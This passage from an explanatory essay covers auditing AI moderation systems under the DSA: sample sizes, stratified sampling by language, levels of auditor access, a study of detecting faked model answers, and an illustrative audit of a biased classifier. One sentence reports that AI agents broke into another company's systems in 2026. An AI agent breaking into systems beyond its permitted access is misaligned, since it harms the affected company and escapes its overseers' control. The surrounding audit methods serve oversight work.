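Ku and Siddiqui compared the decisions of two models with those of the replacements that the models' host recommends. The decisions differed in 19 of 50 cases for one pair and 32 of 50 for the other. These figures are a good reason not to assume that a replacement would make the same decisions as the model it replaces, but they don't predict how often decisions would differ in moderation, because the cases were not posts, the replacements ran with different settings, and one of the older models had approved 49 of its 50 cases.

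Losing the verifier matters less if the moderation model is still available, because the auditor can test the explanation directly on that model and ignore the verifier's approval. A platform should therefore preserve the moderation model first. It can also choose a verifier with public weights and store a copy, or measure the verifier's errors while it still has access and keep all the verifier's answers. If the platform did none of this, the audit report should describe the verifier's approval as untested.

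### How much can 300 decisions show?

The auditor also has to choose which decisions to examine. Sekwenz and colleagues reviewed the sampling methods in the first risk assessments and audits under the DSA. They found that EY's audits used samples such as 25 items when there were more than 250 to choose from, while KPMG and Deloitte gave less detail.

The earlier example of 300 notices without a false reason is one case of a general formula. If an auditor tests n randomly drawn decisions and finds no failures, the 95 percent upper limit is the failure rate p at which such a clean result would occur only 5 percent of the time:

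(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 300 decisions, p is 0.0099, or about 1 percent. Dividing 3 by n gives nearly the same answer.

| Decisions examined | Failures found | 95% upper limit | Possible failures in a million removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 11.3% | 113,000 |
| 40 | 1 | 11.3% | 113,000 |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% | 16,000 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

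The second row corresponds to EY's practice of extending a sample of 25 to at least 40 after finding an exception. If all the additional items pass, the limit is the same as it would have been without the exception. A limit of 11 percent may be acceptable for a process that works the same way every time, such as software filling in a template. It is too loose for explanations, because whether they are true can change from one post to the next.

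The auditor has to define a failure before drawing the sample. For example, she could count an explanation as a failure if the score stays above the threshold after she deletes the words it cites. The limit covers only the failures this test can detect.

An auditor who is checking reasons should also draw her sample from the platform's internal log of restrictions. Sekwenz and colleagues distinguish samples of everything users upload from samples of what is left after moderation. The second kind contains no removed posts, and it keeps shrinking. In a Twitter study they cite, about 2 percent of the data became unavailable each month during the first 18 months.

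### Languages and categories that need their own samples

Suppose 0.5 percent of removals concern posts in Maltese, and the platform gives a false reason for every one of them. A random sample of 300 removals would contain 1.5 Maltese posts on average, and would contain none 22 percent of the time (0.995 to the power of 300). The auditor could truthfully report an overall failure rate below 1 percent even though the reason given for every Maltese removal was false.

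Stratified sampling avoids this problem. The auditor divides the log into groups, called strata, and draws a separate sample from each. If she examines 300 Maltese removals and finds no failures, the 1 percent limit applies to Maltese too. She needs about as many decisions for Maltese as for German, even though the German group is far larger.

Samples of 300 decisions for each of the EU's 24 official languages would total 7,200. With a limit of 5 percent, 59 per language would be enough, or 1,416 in total. Dividing each language by the database's seventeen categories would create 408 groups, and Sekwenz and colleagues repeat a warning that such groups can become too numerous or too small to interpret. The auditor should therefore reserve separate samples for groups in which errors are likely or especially harmful, such as posts about Ruritanians, and sample the rest together.

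To estimate the overall failure rate, the auditor then has to weight each group by its share of all removals. She should also expect some of the limits to be wrong. If each of 24 limits has a 5 percent chance of being too low, about one will be too low on average.

Assigning posts to groups takes judgment. Sekwenz and colleagues give the example of a TikTok post with German text in the background, French speech, hashtags in English and French, and an English description. They recommend that at least two people label every item and that a panel of experts settle disagreements. *Can't LLMs do that?* (2025) describes a workshop that some of the same researchers ran with twelve experts. It concludes that language models could help label more content but that people would still have to oversee them.

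### What each level of access allows

| Access | What the auditor can establish | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Published data only | Whether the platform filed reasons, how often it cited each clause, and whether its totals agree | The removed posts, and whether the reasons are true |
| Permission to query the system | Which changes to a post reverse the decision, and whether similar posts get different outcomes | Past versions, inputs that the auditor can't vary, and whether users face the same system |
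| Weights and logs | How the stored model handles past posts, which restrictions had no notice, and how people labelled the training data | Entries that were false or missing from the start |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least permission to query the system, because the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. That guarantee holds only if the platform connects the auditor to the same system its users face and passes on the system's real answers.

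Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested how well an auditor could detect false answers. They trained 1,500 small classifiers and mixed each classifier's real answers with answers it had given to a different input. A second network acted as the auditor and tried to tell the two apart. With only yes-or-no answers, it did no better than chance, regardless of its size or the number of queries. When it was also given the classifier's score and then its internal layers, it ranked a false answer as more suspicious than a real one about 69 percent of the time on average, up from 50 percent.

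In a second task, the network estimated how differently a classifier treated two groups, and extra queries helped more than access to the classifier's internals. Goyal and colleagues used artificial classifiers with five input features, much simpler than any moderation model. But the difference between the tasks makes sense, because an auditor doesn't need a model's weights to compare how often it removes posts about Ruritanians and Freedonians, as long as the model's answers are real.

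*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues for access to both a model's internals and information about its development, such as training data and documentation. For the faulty Ruritanian model, the training data would reveal more than the weights, because the labels show directly that annotators marked nearly every post containing "Ruritanian" as hateful. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists approval emails and decision logs as useful materials, and these might show who set the threshold at 0.80 and why.

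Working inside the company doesn't guarantee broad access. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, the only outside investigation was by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to Goyal and colleagues. The two sides had agreed on seven questions in advance, and the researchers couldn't query the main model involved. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) adds that outsiders often notice behaviour that controlled tests miss, so complaints like the bakery owner's are useful even to an auditor with full access.

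### Privacy, trade secrets and evasion

Keeping removed posts for an audit means holding personal data that users may want deleted. A platform could limit this by keeping full records only for appealed decisions and a daily random sample. The auditor should supply the random number that selects the sample, and only after the platform has made that day's decisions, so that the platform can't treat the sampled posts more carefully.

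Trade secrets are a weaker objection, because auditors can examine a model without taking it away. Casper and colleagues describe secure rooms at the company's offices, confidentiality duties like those of financial auditors, and interfaces that let auditors test a model's internals without copying its weights. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) suggests that only technical evaluators should see the weights, in rooms with no outside network and no way to export data.

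The risk that users will evade moderation is a good reason to restrict publication, but not to restrict the audit. If users knew the threshold and could query the classifier freely, they could reword an attack until it scored just below the threshold, at 0.79. An auditor can examine the threshold in confidence and publish the failure rates, sample sizes and types of test.

### Models that decide by explicit rules

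An auditor would need less of this evidence if the moderation system followed rules that people could read. The simplest such system is a list of forbidden words. A rule that removes every post containing both a nationality and "parasites" is a complete explanation of its decisions, and anyone can re-run it. But it would also remove the post about the Ruritanian neighbour and the mosquitoes.

Clarke, Hall and colleagues (2023), in *Rule By Example*, tried to combine readable rules with the accuracy of neural networks. Each rule matches posts that contain certain words and comes with an example post. When a new post matches some rules, one network turns those rules' examples into a list of numbers, and a second network does the same for the post. If the two lists are similar enough, the system flags the post, then looks up the matching rules and the most similar examples to present as the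 explanation.

The table shows F1 scores for hateful posts. The first and last rows use the same general list of 2,957 word rules.

| System | HateXplain (Twitter and Gab) | Jigsaw (Wikipedia comments) | Contextual Abuse Dataset (Reddit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word rules alone | 0.719 | 0.226 | 0.290 |
| Better of two ordinary neural classifiers | 0.824 | 0.581 | 0.463 |
| Rule By Example | 0.837 | 0.604 | 0.476 |

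Rule By Example beat the ordinary classifiers by 1.3 to 2.3 points and the word rules by 12 to 38. But in the Reddit data, slightly more than half of the posts it flagged were labeled not hateful. The networks it used are much older than today's moderation models, so the scores don't show how a current version would compare.

The displayed rule doesn't decide the outcome. The rule "contains 'Ruritanian'", for example, matches both the attack on landlords and the bakery's advertisement. If the system removes one and keeps the other, the difference comes from the similarity score, which the rule doesn't explain. If no rule matches, the system compares the post with randomly chosen examples and could still flag it. In one published example, the rule given for flagging a comment about gay people on television matches any text that contains both "so" and "gay".

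The newer system in *Case as Judge* decides by a vote among past cases, which leaves open the similar question of why it considers two posts alike. A platform could instead ask a language model whether a post attacks someone and whether the target is a national group, then apply a fixed rule that removes the post only if both answers are yes. The auditor could check the last step exactly. She would still have to test why the model answered yes to each question, but those questions are narrower than whether the post breaks the policy.

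### An audit file for the Ruritanian post

The following file is an illustration, not an established procedure. It assumes that the auditor has the logs and a working copy of the classifier from the day of the removal. An auditor would have to justify the sample sizes and tests for the platform being audited.

| Claim | Documents | Test | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The platform gave a reason | The notice as sent, the delivery log and the clause in force that day | Match 300 random restrictions from the internal log with their notices | Whether the reasons are true |
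| 2. Certain features influenced this decision | The post, its context, the score, the threshold, and the explanation with its settings | Re-run the post, then delete the cited words and, as a control, uncited ones | Which rule connects the words |
| 3. The system applied the published rule | The policy, the labelling guidelines and the training labels | Run 300 attacks on 30 nationalities and 300 harmless counterparts, including posts that only mention an insult | Other rules that would give the same results |
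| 4. The system applies the rule consistently across decisions | Logs of posts removed and left up, with model and policy versions | Draw separate samples by nationality and language, have people label them without seeing the outcome, and compare removal rates | The cause of any difference, and groups without their own sample |

Suppose the auditor runs these tests on both of the platforms from the earlier comparison. The results below are invented.

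| Result | Model that responds to attacks | Model that responds to "Ruritanian" |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions with a matching notice | 300 of 300 | 300 of 300 |
| Score without "parasites" | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| Score without "Ruritanian" | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Test attacks removed | 294 of 300 | 10 of 300 |
| Harmless test posts removed | 3 of 300 | 10 of 300, all about Ruritanians |
| Harmless posts about Ruritania removed, according to the log | 30 of 1,000 | 940 of 1,000 |
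| Harmless posts about other countries removed, according to the log | 30 of 1,000 | 30 of 1,000 |

Both platforms pass the test for claim 1, and the auditor can estimate that less than about 1 percent of restrictions lack a matching notice. She would still record a breach of Article 17, because the one-sentence notice is incomplete.

On claim 2, the auditor can confirm that both words mattered to the first platform's model. She can confirm only "Ruritanian" for the second platform's model, so that platform's notice misstates what drove the decision. The second platform also fails on claims 3 and 4, because its model leaves up attacks on every other nationality and removes almost every harmless post about Ruritania. The first platform's results support claim 3 against the rival rules that the test posts could distinguish, and claim 4 for the nationalities and languages that were sampled separately.

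If the platform had deleted the old classifier, the auditor could still report on claim 1 and, from the logs, on claim 4. She would have only indirect evidence for claim 3 and would have to leave claim 2 unresolved, however convincing the explanation was.
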